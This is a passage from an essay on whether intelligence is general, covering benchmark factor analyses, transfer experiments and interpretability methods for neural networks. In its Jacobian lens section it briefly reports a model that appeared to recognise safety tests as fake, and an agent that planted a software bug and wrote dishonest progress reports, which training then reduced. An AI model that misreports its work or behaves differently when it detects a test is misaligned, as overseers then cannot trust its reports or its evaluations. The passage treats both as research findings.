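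Yudkowsky replied that a chimpanzee raised among people is surrounded by human knowledge and still can't become an engineer. Human and chimpanzee brains differ fairly little in design, so he argued that some small difference must matter a great deal. Hanson thought the important change might have been the ability to copy from one another, which let knowledge build up. These positions are closer than they seem, since a small improvement in learning could be necessary for human ability even if most of what any person can do comes from what others discovered.

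Language models provide some evidence for both sides. They depend on an enormous amount of human content, as Hanson would expect. But through one general training procedure, they have acquired far more common-sense knowledge than Cyc, a project Hanson praised in 2008, whose staff entered such facts by hand. There could still be a short theory of that procedure, as Sutton's second lesson allows.

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, applied the idea of separate abilities to machines. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he suggested that AI could come to cover all human work as a collection of services, each doing a limited job such as translating or designing circuits. Some services would develop others, so if a hospital wanted to interpret a new type of scan, one service might collect examples, another train a model on them and a third test the result. The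 collection could keep taking on new tasks without any part of it being generally intelligent.

Drexler's collection improves on the beaver with a thousand built-in skills because it can add another. He also separated learning a task from doing it, so a finished translation service wouldn't need to be able to learn anything else. But the process that develops services would have to handle unforeseen tasks. Drexler regarded this process as ordinary research and development, which people could divide into tasks and automate piece by piece. If he was wrong, the part of the system that decides what to build would need general ability.

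Since 2019 the market has mostly moved toward general systems, and a single language model now translates, writes programs and answers medical questions. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) argue that large models use too much energy and reason deeply only in subjects like mathematics and coding, where people have already worked out precise concepts. They would instead train small models, each on carefully chosen material from one field, and have a general-purpose "orchestrator" divide each question among them. For a question about a new drug, it might send the legal part to one model and the biochemistry to another.

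Specialists of this kind could well be cheaper to run. But the orchestrator is the weak point in the argument against general intelligence, because dividing an unfamiliar problem into the right parts is often the hardest step in solving it. Belova and colleagues describe the orchestrator as a lightweight model, and the plan depends on whether such a model can do that job.

### LeCun, Hassabis and the meaning of "general"

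LeCun objects to the goal of general AI as well as to language models. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which he wrote with three co-authors, proposes replacing that goal with fast learning. It argues that even humans aren't general. We are good at what our ancestors needed for survival, and we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots. The paper's example is the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. He is excellent by human standards, but it isn't difficult to write a program that beats him, so on this view humans are bad at chess.

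Goldfeder and colleagues want a goal for AI that is feasible, consistent and measurable, and they think all existing definitions fail. They reject Legg and Hutter's definition as unfeasible because no finite system could do well in every computable environment. They call the definitions of Chollet and of Hendrycks and colleagues inconsistent because these use "general" for a human range of abilities. The criticism of Legg and Hutter seems unfair, since their measure is a scale on which systems can score higher or lower, and they never required success everywhere. The complaint about consistency would disappear if everyone wrote "human-range" instead of "general". Goldfeder and colleagues answer that words matter when they name the aim of a whole field.

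In place of AGI, they propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system has it if it can adapt to outperform people at anything people can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They measure it by how fast the system learns a new skill. They expect engineers to build it by combining specialised modules, learning from unlabelled data and using world models. They don't think the same AI should fold both proteins and laundry. They don't specify what makes a task useful, though this determines which tasks count.

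Their proposal keeps much of what other people mean by general AI. A system that could quickly learn any human task would satisfy many definitions of AGI, and they admit that their definition is close to Chollet's. They reject the idea of a single system that does everything at once, but they still believe in an ability to learn. A theory of how to learn quickly would therefore have something to explain, even if "general intelligence" were a bad name for it.

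LeCun had already said in public that human intelligence isn't general, and in December 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he argued that the human brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues quote his conclusion that brains "are in fact extremely general". He also thought it remarkable that people had invented chess at all, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

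People who hold this view reply that real people have limited time, memory and attention, and can therefore handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Counting the possible rules for answering yes-or-no questions supports them. A rule that gives a yes or no answer for every combination of *n* yes-or-no facts must cover 2ⁿ combinations, so there are 2 to the power of 2ⁿ possible rules. Three facts allow 256 rules. With 30 facts there are about a billion combinations, and writing down one arbitrary rule would take about a billion bits.

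Neither argument fully succeeds. Hassabis's comparison with a Turing machine doesn't show that people are extremely general, because an old home computer with unlimited extra memory could also compute anything computable, and nobody would call it that. His point about inventing chess is better evidence because it relies on what people actually manage to learn. On the other side, nearly all of those billion-bit rules are arbitrary lists of answers that nobody would want to learn, so our inability to learn them isn't much of a limitation.

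### The No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the No Free Lunch theorem, under which no method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. David Wolpert proved a version for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready published one for optimization the following year.

Suppose an unknown function gives "yes" or "no" for each of three inputs, A, B and C. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 such functions. You learn that A and B both give "yes", and have to predict the answer for C. Only two of the eight functions fit what you have learned.

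| Remaining function | A | B | C | A learner that guesses "yes" | A learner that guesses "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | yes | yes | yes | Right | Wrong |
| Second | yes | yes | no | Wrong | Right |

If both functions are equally likely, each learner is right half the time. The same happens for any other values of A and B, so every learner averages 50%, no better than tossing a coin. This is because the known values carry no information about the third when all eight functions are equally likely.

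Suppose A, B and C are Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and the question is whether the sun rises. The theorem gives equal weight to a world where the sun stops rising on Wednesday and one where it keeps rising. In our world, the sun is much more likely to keep rising. If patterns like this continue 99 times out of 100, a learner that expects them to continue will be right 99% of the time, compared with 1% for a learner that expects a change.

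Regular functions are also extremely rare among all possible functions. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of 1,000 yes-or-no answers. A program that produces one of these lists and is more than ten bits shorter than it must be less than 990 bits long, and there are fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ such programs. So fewer than one list in a thousand can be shortened by that much. Almost all the lists in the theorem's average therefore have no pattern worth learning.

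A general learner needs only to exploit the regularities of the real world, for example that objects persist and similar causes usually have similar effects. One way to express this is to give simple environments extra weight, as Legg and Hutter do. Such a learner is specialised in a sense, because it would do badly in a world of pure chance, but that is no reason to deny that it is general in ours. How to exploit regularity would be a good subject for a theory of intelligence.

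The theorem shows that every learner has to assume something. It leaves open whether one modest set of assumptions is enough for all the subjects people care about or each subject needs its own. A specialized learner with correct extra assumptions will often learn faster, as AlphaFold did with its built-in assumptions about geometry.

The paper has a better argument about resources. A system with a fixed amount of energy for learning can put it all into one task, or divide it among many and do each less well. With 100 units of energy and 50 unrelated tasks, each task gets 2 units. But suppose the system uses 60 units to learn things that help with all 50 tasks, and divides the other 40 among them. Each task then benefits from 60.8 units, far more than 2, though still less than the 100 that a specialist would get. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks together can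 help when the tasks share structure. When they don't, the tasks can compete for space in the network, and performance gets worse. The case for specialisation therefore depends on how much different tasks have in common, which people have to find out by experiment.

### Can intelligence be ranked on one scale?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that there is no line running from narrow AI through human level to superintelligence, though people who predict when AI will "pass" human intelligence usually imagine one. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but they think there is no principled way to decide how much each goal and environment should count. One formula might give a system a score of 3.56, while an equally reasonable formula would give it a very different score.

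People who hold this view think that using humans as the standard makes the problem worse. Humans can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, and most of our plans would fail at the bottom of the sea. Calling a language model unintelligent because it fails at tasks we find easy, they argue, is like calling humans unintelligent because they are worse than dolphins at echolocation. This argument has some merit, but although the range of environments we can handle is limited at any given time, we can extend it in ways that other animals can't, such as by building submarines.

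Chilson and Schwitzgebel call artificial intelligence "strange intelligence". It combines superhuman ability with mistakes that few people would make, sometimes within one subject. For example, a change to a picture that no human would notice can make an image classifier mistake one object for another. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point to experiments in which classifiers responded consistently to features of the pictures that people can't see. They compare the errors to optical illusions, which we don't regard as evidence that humans lack intelligence.

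It follows that a ridiculous mistake doesn't show that a system lacks broad ability and that, as with chess, an excellent score on one kind of test doesn't show that the system has it. This seems right, and it applies to ARC-AGI scores as much as to IQ scores.

Some systems can still be ranked without one correct formula. If one system beats another at every task, it will come out ahead however we weight the tasks. A single number can also be useful when abilities rise and fall together, just as one figure for inflation can be useful although prices change at different rates. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a linear scale loses more information the weaker the correlations between abilities are. They think these correlations are weak across species, but researchers have found strong ones among language models.

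### A common factor in test scores

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this with a general factor, the weighted combination of a person's scores that explains as much as possible of the differences between people. With ten tests, the factor would explain only about 10% of the differences in scores if the tests had nothing in common, and 100% if they all measured exactly the same thing. In humans it usually explains 40% to 50%.

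Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for a similar factor in machines. The final version of their study began with 3,862 models from a public repository in March 2024. They removed near-copies, which left 591 models, and analyzed their scores on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, mathematics and reasoning. Every pair of tests was positively correlated. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models and ten tests, and also finds one dominant factor. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, used fewer models but examined how the factor changed over time.

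| Study | Models | Tests | Differences explained by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90%, or 77% after adjusting for release date |

The adjustment for release date is needed because newer models are usually better at everything. If you tested cars from 1920 and 2020, the faster cars would also have better brakes, but this wouldn't mean that good brakes make a car fast. After Krakauer removed the average improvement over time from each test, the factor was weaker but still large.

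*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues, who examined 29 models and found three factors rather than one: comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension had a correlation of 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. The choice of tests also affects the result. Three of the 12 tests that Ilić and Gignac used, which covered knowledge of ethics, health and miscellaneous facts, had correlations of 0.98 or more, so they were nearly the same test. None of the 12 involved spatial reasoning.

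Shared training data is a more basic problem. Krakauer points out that these models all learn from overlapping collections of internet text, which could produce the correlations without any shared mechanism. For example, French and chemistry might have nothing in common, but every company might train on the same mixture of French and chemistry texts. A company with more money would use more of the mixture, so its model would do better at both subjects. Scores in the two subjects would then be correlated across models, even though knowing French doesn't help with chemistry. A common factor among models can therefore reflect their makers' budgets.

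*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, finds that one main factor explains about half of the differences in benchmark scores. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability produces this factor, and improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, but companies do all of it because customers want every ability. "Claudiness" is a weaker second factor that favours operating computers and completing long tasks over vision and advanced mathematics. The models highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Epoch AI takes this as a little evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming and this hadn't made its models exceptional at mathematics.

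A separate analysis by Epoch AI gives some support to the deep world. The typical correlation was 0.79 between tests in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 between tests in different categories. The gap would probably be bigger if companies had to improve each category separately, unless they had been improving them all at about the same pace. Epoch AI warns that tests covering a wide range of release dates tend to have higher correlations.

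Krakauer thinks models are becoming more specialised. The factor explained 92% of the differences on five tests among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven from the next six months. He reports a further fall to 64% on four tests, but he had only four later models, too few for a statistical check. Even the first comparison uses very small groups, so the decline is suggestive at best.

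He also removed the common factor and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as a trade-off, in which a model gets better at one thing at the expense of another. But his factor is close to a plain average of the five tests, and five scores measured relative to their own average must add up to zero, so when some are above it, others must be below. This alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, so the negative average is not evidence of a trade-off. The pattern of individual correlations could still be meaningful, for example that competition mathematics groups with advanced science, and school arithmetic with coding.

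A strong common factor is also compatible with large gaps in ability, because these statistics describe only differences between models. If every model scored zero at storing new memories, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, that test would contribute nothing to the correlations, and the factor could look perfect even though every model lacked an important ability. The common factor is therefore good evidence that one number can summarise how recent language models compare on the usual tests, but weak evidence that they contain one general intelligence. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether they measured intelligence or only achievement.

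### Does training in mathematics improve other abilities?

A better test is to train a model on one kind of task and see whether it improves at another, an effect researchers call transfer. If all skills depended on one ability, training in mathematics should help with nearly everything, but if skills were completely separate, it should help only with mathematics.

These experiments often use mathematics because a computer can easily check the answers. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) also cites research suggesting that learning mathematics improves general reasoning in people. Most of the experiments use reinforcement learning, with a program that rewards correct answers.

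*When Domains Interact* (2026) reports on a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, which researchers trained separately on mathematics, science, logic and puzzles. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by about 20 percentage points whichever subject they used, which suggests strong transfer to mathematics. But training in other subjects hardly changed the model's logic and puzzle scores, which improved mainly with training in logic or puzzles. Science was in between. If one general ability had improved, it is hard to see why it would help with mathematics and not with logic.

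The result may owe more to the large amount of mathematics the model had read before the experiment than to transfer. Practice at working through problems of any kind may have taught the model to use what it knew. The paper describes abilities as "activated", which fits this explanation. Similarly, a pupil who learns to check each step before answering may do better in a mathematics exam without having learned any new mathematics.

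Two other studies support transfer from mathematics to programming. *ROSS* (2026) describes a method in which a model relearns from selected parts of its own attempts at problems. Training on mathematics problems improved a larger Qwen model on every programming and instruction-following test the researchers ran. Training on programming problems had mixed effects on mathematics. Scores fell by 1.77 points on one competition and rose by 1.61 and 2.70 on two others. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trains a model to pick the best of several proposed answers. Training on mathematics also made the model better at picking programs, but training on programs helped only slightly with mathematics.

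The difference between the mathematics and programming results may be due to better feedback in mathematics. According to the second study, a program with a mistake in it can pass a small set of tests, so the model is sometimes rewarded for faulty code, whereas checking a mathematical answer is more reliable. If so, the difference reflects how the answers were marked and is not evidence that mathematics is closer to the core of intelligence than programming.

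*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compares models that had already improved at mathematics, and finds that some also improved in other subjects while others didn't. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) helps to explain this inconsistency. The researchers gave two models, Qwen3 and Gemma-3, the same mathematics training. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding programming problems made Qwen3 better at programming but didn't help on all tasks. When the researchers trained the models to imitate worked answers, Gemma-3 got worse on all the tasks outside mathematics, while Qwen3 improved at some knowledge and planning tasks but lost some of its abilities elsewhere.

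These experiments count against both extreme views. Skills aren't completely separate, because training in one subject often changes performance in another. But there can't be a single ability that improves with any good practice, since the same practice helped one model and harmed another. The results are consistent with tasks sharing some parts of a model and competing for others, with effects that depend on what the model has already learned. We can learn less from them about the first and longest stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, because all these models had already completed it. If language models have a broad shared ability, most of it probably came from that stage.

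### Predicting orbits without gravity

A model could also improve at many tasks by learning separate tricks for each. In 2025 Keyon Vafa of Harvard and three colleagues tested for this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, using a subject where everyone knows the underlying rule. By Newton's law, the gravitational force between two bodies depends only on their masses and the distance between them:

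$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

If the distance between two bodies doubles, the gravitational force between them falls to a quarter. The same law explains every planet's orbit, so a model that had found it could use it for much more than predicting where a planet will go next.

Researchers simulated about ten million sequences of planets orbiting a sun and trained a network of roughly 100 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. The network became very accurate, even for solar systems that weren't in its training data. They then trained it a little further to predict forces, using some examples of the forces acting on planets. This should have been easy for a model that had learned Newton's law, but the network predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers used a program to search for the formula that best described those predictions, it found a nonsensical one that looked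 nothing like Newton's law. It also found a different formula for each of several groups of solar systems. The network behaved as if it had learned separate rules of thumb rather than a single law. Leading language models from 2025 also failed to apply the right law when given positions and a few of the forces.

This result is the clearest support for the many-tools view among these experiments. The network predicted the planets' motion accurately but apparently didn't learn about gravity, which also supports Deutsch's claim that a system can predict very well without having an explanation. The result challenges the argument that language models must understand the world because they predict text so accurately.

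The history of astronomy suggests some caution about how far to take this result. In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler discovered that planets move in ellipses, and astronomers could predict their positions accurately long before Newton explained why they move that way. Fitting an ellipse to a planet's recent positions is nearly enough to predict the next one. The network's training did not reward discovering anything deeper. Training on a wider range of problems, such as falling objects, tides and spacecraft as well as planets, would make a single law more useful than a separate trick for each. Testing whether a network would then learn that law would take a different experiment.

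## How far builders understand the systems they have made

Vafa and his colleagues judged their orbit network by its predictions. Interpretability researchers look inside networks and try to work out what they compute. So far they have explained one kind of tiny network almost completely, some of what AlphaZero has learned about chess, and scattered parts of what language models do.

### Deep Blue

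People wrote nearly all of Deep Blue's instructions, so its makers didn't need interpretability research. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that someone with its code can see what each part does and how it relates to the rest.

Nobody could follow a whole calculation, since a three-minute search could cover about 23 billion positions. But an engineer who wanted to know why the machine preferred one move to another could take the line of play it expected after each move, look up the features behind the two final scores, and find, for example, that one line left a rook on a better file. Someone on the team had given each of those features its meaning.

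### A clock with five hands

The weights of a trained network come with no explanation of what they do. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) chose a very small network and a very simple task, and managed to work out what the weights were doing.

The task was addition with remainders, which works like a clock. On a 12-hour clock, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The network's clock had 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112, so 55 + 71 came to 126 − 113, or 13. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums (113 × 113) without telling it the rule. It soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the others, much like the table-based calculators in Yudkowsky's parable. After about 10,000 passes through the same training sums, it began to get nearly all the others right too. Researchers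 call this late improvement "grokking".

Nanda studied the weights and found that the network had learned to add by rotation. A simplified version has three steps:

1. Turn each number into an angle. If each unit is 1/113 of a full turn, 55 becomes 55/113 of a turn and 71 becomes 71/113.
2. Add the angles. The total is 126/113 of a turn. A full turn leads back to the start, so the hand points to 13/113, and the network never has to subtract 113.
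3. For each possible answer, turn the hand back by that amount. The right answer brings it back exactly to the start.

The network represents an angle by its sine and cosine, which give the position of the tip of the hand. It can then add two angles by multiplying and adding these numbers, as in the school formula

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Here a and b are the numbers to add, and w is the angle the hand turns for each unit. Each possible answer c gets the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest, at 1, when c is right.

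One slow hand would make the network's answers unreliable. In the example, the right answer, 13, would score 1, but 14 would score 0.998. The network therefore uses five hands, which move 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 positions for each unit, and adds their scores. If all five counted equally, 13 would score 5 and 14 would score about −2.

Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the network. Removing any one of the five speeds from its output sharply increased its errors, while removing everything except the five speeds reduced its loss by 70%. They also replaced 433 of its 512 neurons with simple formulas based on the explanation, and the loss rose by only 3% with no change in accuracy. These tests are demanding because replacing parts of the network according to a wrong explanation would probably have ruined it.

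The explanation also shows what happened during grokking. The rotation method started to form after about 1,400 passes, while the network was still doing badly on new sums. Training penalised large weights, as AlphaZero's did, and rotation needs smaller weights than memorising thousands of sums. The network's results on new sums improved suddenly, but only once it began to lose its memorised answers after about 9,400 passes. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as a change from rote memorisation to "principled understanding". Whether or not a network can understand anything, this one had learned a rule that covers every case, which the orbit network apparently hadn't.

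Even for modular addition, this understanding has gaps. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes earlier findings that networks trained with different settings can learn quite different methods for the same sums, though it argues that the methods share an abstract pattern. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies a simpler network and finds that its random starting weights determine which rotation speeds it uses. Three years after Nanda found this solution, researchers were still working out why training produces it. His analysis also took a lot of manual work, even though the task is simple.

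### Chess concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero is as narrow as Deep Blue, but nobody wrote its chess knowledge, so people can't look it up. In 2021 Thomas McGrath and colleagues looked inside it for ideas that human players already had. A common tool for this is a probe, a simple formula that estimates a concept, such as which side has more valuable pieces, from the numbers inside the network. If the formula works on new positions, the network contains that information. Nanda and colleagues report McGrath's finding that AlphaZero acquired many human concepts between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps, and reinvented human opening theory between 25,000 and 60,000.

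A probe can find only concepts that someone has thought to look for. The network may also contain a concept without using it to choose moves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to address both problems in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. To test whether AlphaZero used some known concepts, they strengthened those concepts inside the network. AlphaZero then solved more puzzles that depended on them.

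The researchers then looked for concepts that people didn't have. They treated a concept as a direction, meaning a pattern of increases and decreases in the network's internal numbers, and searched for directions associated with the plans AlphaZero chooses. They kept the directions that contained information absent from human games and that another program could learn from examples.

Finally, the researchers tried to teach these concepts to four grandmasters. Each player solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The last column below shows the numbers of puzzles, calculated from the percentages.

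| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in each test | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 12 | 5 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 12 | 3 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 12 | 2 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 16 | 1 |

All four grandmasters improved, but they solved only eleven more puzzles between them. No comparison group took the second test without the lessons, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster might also have just learned to expect odd moves. The results are encouraging evidence that people can gain some of AlphaZero's knowledge of chess, but a larger study could easily give a different result.

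In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero would have moved it further forward first, to provoke a pawn into attacking it, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn's advance weakened the defences around the opponent's king so much that giving up a queen was justified in one later line. The grandmaster called the idea "clever". The lesson didn't work for another concept, which involved taking space on the board instead of winning back material. One player found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a different puzzle afterwards.

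Even when grandmasters learned to recognise a plan from AlphaZero's examples, they learned more about chess than about the network. They still didn't know how AlphaZero calculates that the plan is good.

### How researchers trace a language model's steps

Language models are harder to study, partly because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers think this happens because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Looking at one neuron at a time is therefore not very informative.

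Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), at the AI company Anthropic, developed a way around this and tried it on a model with 18 layers. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic had released in October 2024. They worked in four stages:

1. They trained a second network to imitate part of the model. In place of the model's neurons it has 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at any moment.
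2. They labelled features by looking at the texts that activate them. A feature that is active in passages about Texas gets the label "Texas".
3. For a particular prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the final answer. They drew the result as a diagram and left out the weak connections.
4. They went back to the original model, weakened or swapped some features, and checked whether its answer changed as the diagram predicted.

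The model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The diagram showed "Dallas" activating "Texas", and "Texas" combining with "capital" to produce "Austin", which suggests that the model had not simply memorised a similar sentence. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model produced "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step, although the researchers also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin operating alongside it.

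Researchers used the same method to see how the model adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimates that the sum is near 92. Another set detects that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and uses something like a memorised table to find that the answer ends in 5. Together, the two results give 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. They found no sign of this method inside it. They suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition in separate ways, since its explanations imitate those in its training text. Asking a model how it works is therefore not a reliable way to find out.

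The same table feature also appeared in unexpected places, including an academic reference that gave volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* and then the year, 1995. The year of each *Polymer* volume is its number plus 1959, so the model could get the last digit by adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. When the researchers swapped in the feature for two numbers that both end in 9, the model predicted 1998. The model used one mechanism for two tasks that look completely different, which would be surprising if every skill were separate.

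Lindsey and colleagues say their diagrams of what a model was doing gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these successes captured only a small part of it. Anthropic writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do."

### Words the model might say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., published by Anthropic in July 2026) introduced a more recent method that is simpler to use, called the "Jacobian lens". It translates a model's internal state into a list of words that the state makes the model more likely to say, immediately or later.

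Models process text in layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next. The lens depends on how a small change in those numbers would affect the numbers in the last layer, from which the model chooses a word:

$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}$$

Here h_ℓ is the list of numbers at layer ℓ, and the fraction is a table of slopes like those used in training. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this table over a thousand prompts and over later positions in the text. Averaging leaves the states that tend to lead to the word "seven" in general, rather than those that do so in one sentence for some accidental reason.

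The lens can show steps that never appear in the output. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, to work out 3² − 2 silently while writing an unrelated sentence, the lens showed 9 and then 7. When a user mentioned taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, the lens showed words such as "unsafe" and "WARNING" before the model had finished reading the message. In some safety tests it showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggests that the model had recognised that it was being tested.

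The researchers call the states that this method picks out the "J-space". When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, the model said that a Spanish passage was in French but still continued the passage in Spanish. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, when researchers stopped Claude from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost its more advanced reasoning. The J-space therefore seems to matter for deliberate reasoning and much less for routine work such as grammar.

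A training experiment provides further evidence that the model uses these states. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 records of an agent that failed to find a software bug and then created one itself. They asked the model to write a progress report as if it were the agent, and another model scored the report's dishonesty from 0 to 1. They then trained Haiku to write about honesty and other principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, even though nobody interrupted it during the test. When they removed the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection, the score rose to 0.22. Removing the same directions from the untrained model left its score at 0.25. In a second test, removing such directions undid only part of the improvement, so the lens did not capture everything the training changed.

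### Are the explanations right?

An explanation of a network is unfaithful if it describes something the network doesn't do, and incomplete if it leaves out something important. In a 2016 Nautilus article by Aaron Bornstein, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin questioned whether the explanation of a neuron that seemed to detect faces was faithful. She pointed out that a complex model may fit many explanations, and asked whether researchers would just pick the one they wanted. She had some reason to worry, because when Jason Yosinski, who had studied that neuron, searched for pictures that strongly activated such neurons, he got pictures that looked like static. They looked like the right objects only when he restricted the search to realistic images.

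Experiments that change a network partly answer Rudin's objection. If replacing the "Texas" feature with a "California" one changes the model's answer from Austin to Sacramento, the label "Texas" has some basis in what the model computes. But the experiment shows only that this feature affects the answer. Other processes may affect it too, and Lindsey and colleagues found several running in parallel for almost every prompt. Their diagrams also describe the imitation network, which could reach the same answer as the original through different steps. The diagrams take as given which earlier words the model uses at each step, so they don't explain why it uses those words.

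It is easy to read too much into the words that the Jacobian lens shows. When Gurnee and colleagues told the model to copy a sentence without thinking about the Golden Gate Bridge, the lens showed both "bridge" and "damn". Across 40 concepts, words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of such trials, compared with 17% for the same model before its final stages of training. The researchers call their interpretation speculative because they hadn't shown that the model's failure caused these words. The instruction itself might have caused them, so they don't establish that the model noticed its failure and was annoyed.

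*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* contains responses to the study from outside experts Anthropic invited to comment. Nanda, by then head of Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, found the main result convincing and reproduced it on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose weights are public. The replication matters because Anthropic had studied its own models. But he expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce many false alarms, partly because it works with single vocabulary items and many concepts have no word of their own. He also doubts some of the finer claims about the J-space.

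In his commentary, Nanda also distinguishes finding a model's variables from finding its algorithms. The lens may show that a model has the number 7 in its working memory, but not how the model calculated it. Lindsey and colleagues try to show the algorithms in their diagrams, and the analysis of the addition network revealed both its variables and its algorithm.

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory of human consciousness that inspired the study, note that the J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in any layer's internal numbers. They also compare the model's false explanation of how it adds to the way people often invent reasons for what they have done. The comparison makes the false explanation less strange, but no more useful to someone who wants to know how the model works.

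Researchers deleted everything in the addition network that their explanation left out, and the network improved. Nobody has been able to do this with a large language model. By that standard, explanations of language models are far from complete, even where they are faithful.

### Opacity and generality are separate

A system's generality and its opacity are separate properties. Deep Blue is narrow and readable, and language models are broad and mostly unreadable, but other systems combine these properties differently.

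| | People can read how it works | Its workings are largely opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Deep Blue, small decision trees | AlphaZero, networks that predict medical risk |
| Broad or general | AIXI, which exists only as mathematics | Large language models |

Narrow networks were opaque long before language models were useful. The Nautilus article describes a project at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center to predict which pneumonia patients would develop serious complications. Neural networks were the most accurate method. Another method produced rules that people could read, and one of these rules would have sent patients with asthma home. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but these patients had done well in the hospital's records because it had always put them in intensive care. The researchers were confident that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, but nobody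 could have seen it by looking at the networks' weights.

In 1996, an even narrower system puzzled its maker, Adrian Thompson of Sussex University. He had a computer design a circuit to tell two tones apart. The computer tried thousands of variations and kept what worked. The finished circuit did the task almost perfectly, but some of its essential parts weren't connected to the rest. Thompson eventually found that they worked through slight electromagnetic interference. The layout failed when he copied it onto other components.

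These systems are opaque because an automatic process kept changing them to improve their results, and nothing in that process rewarded a design that people could follow. People can still read some of what training produces, such as a decision tree or the 16 weights that Samuel's checkers program used at a time. The trouble comes mainly from training large networks, where millions or billions of numbers act together and nobody chose any of them for a reason.

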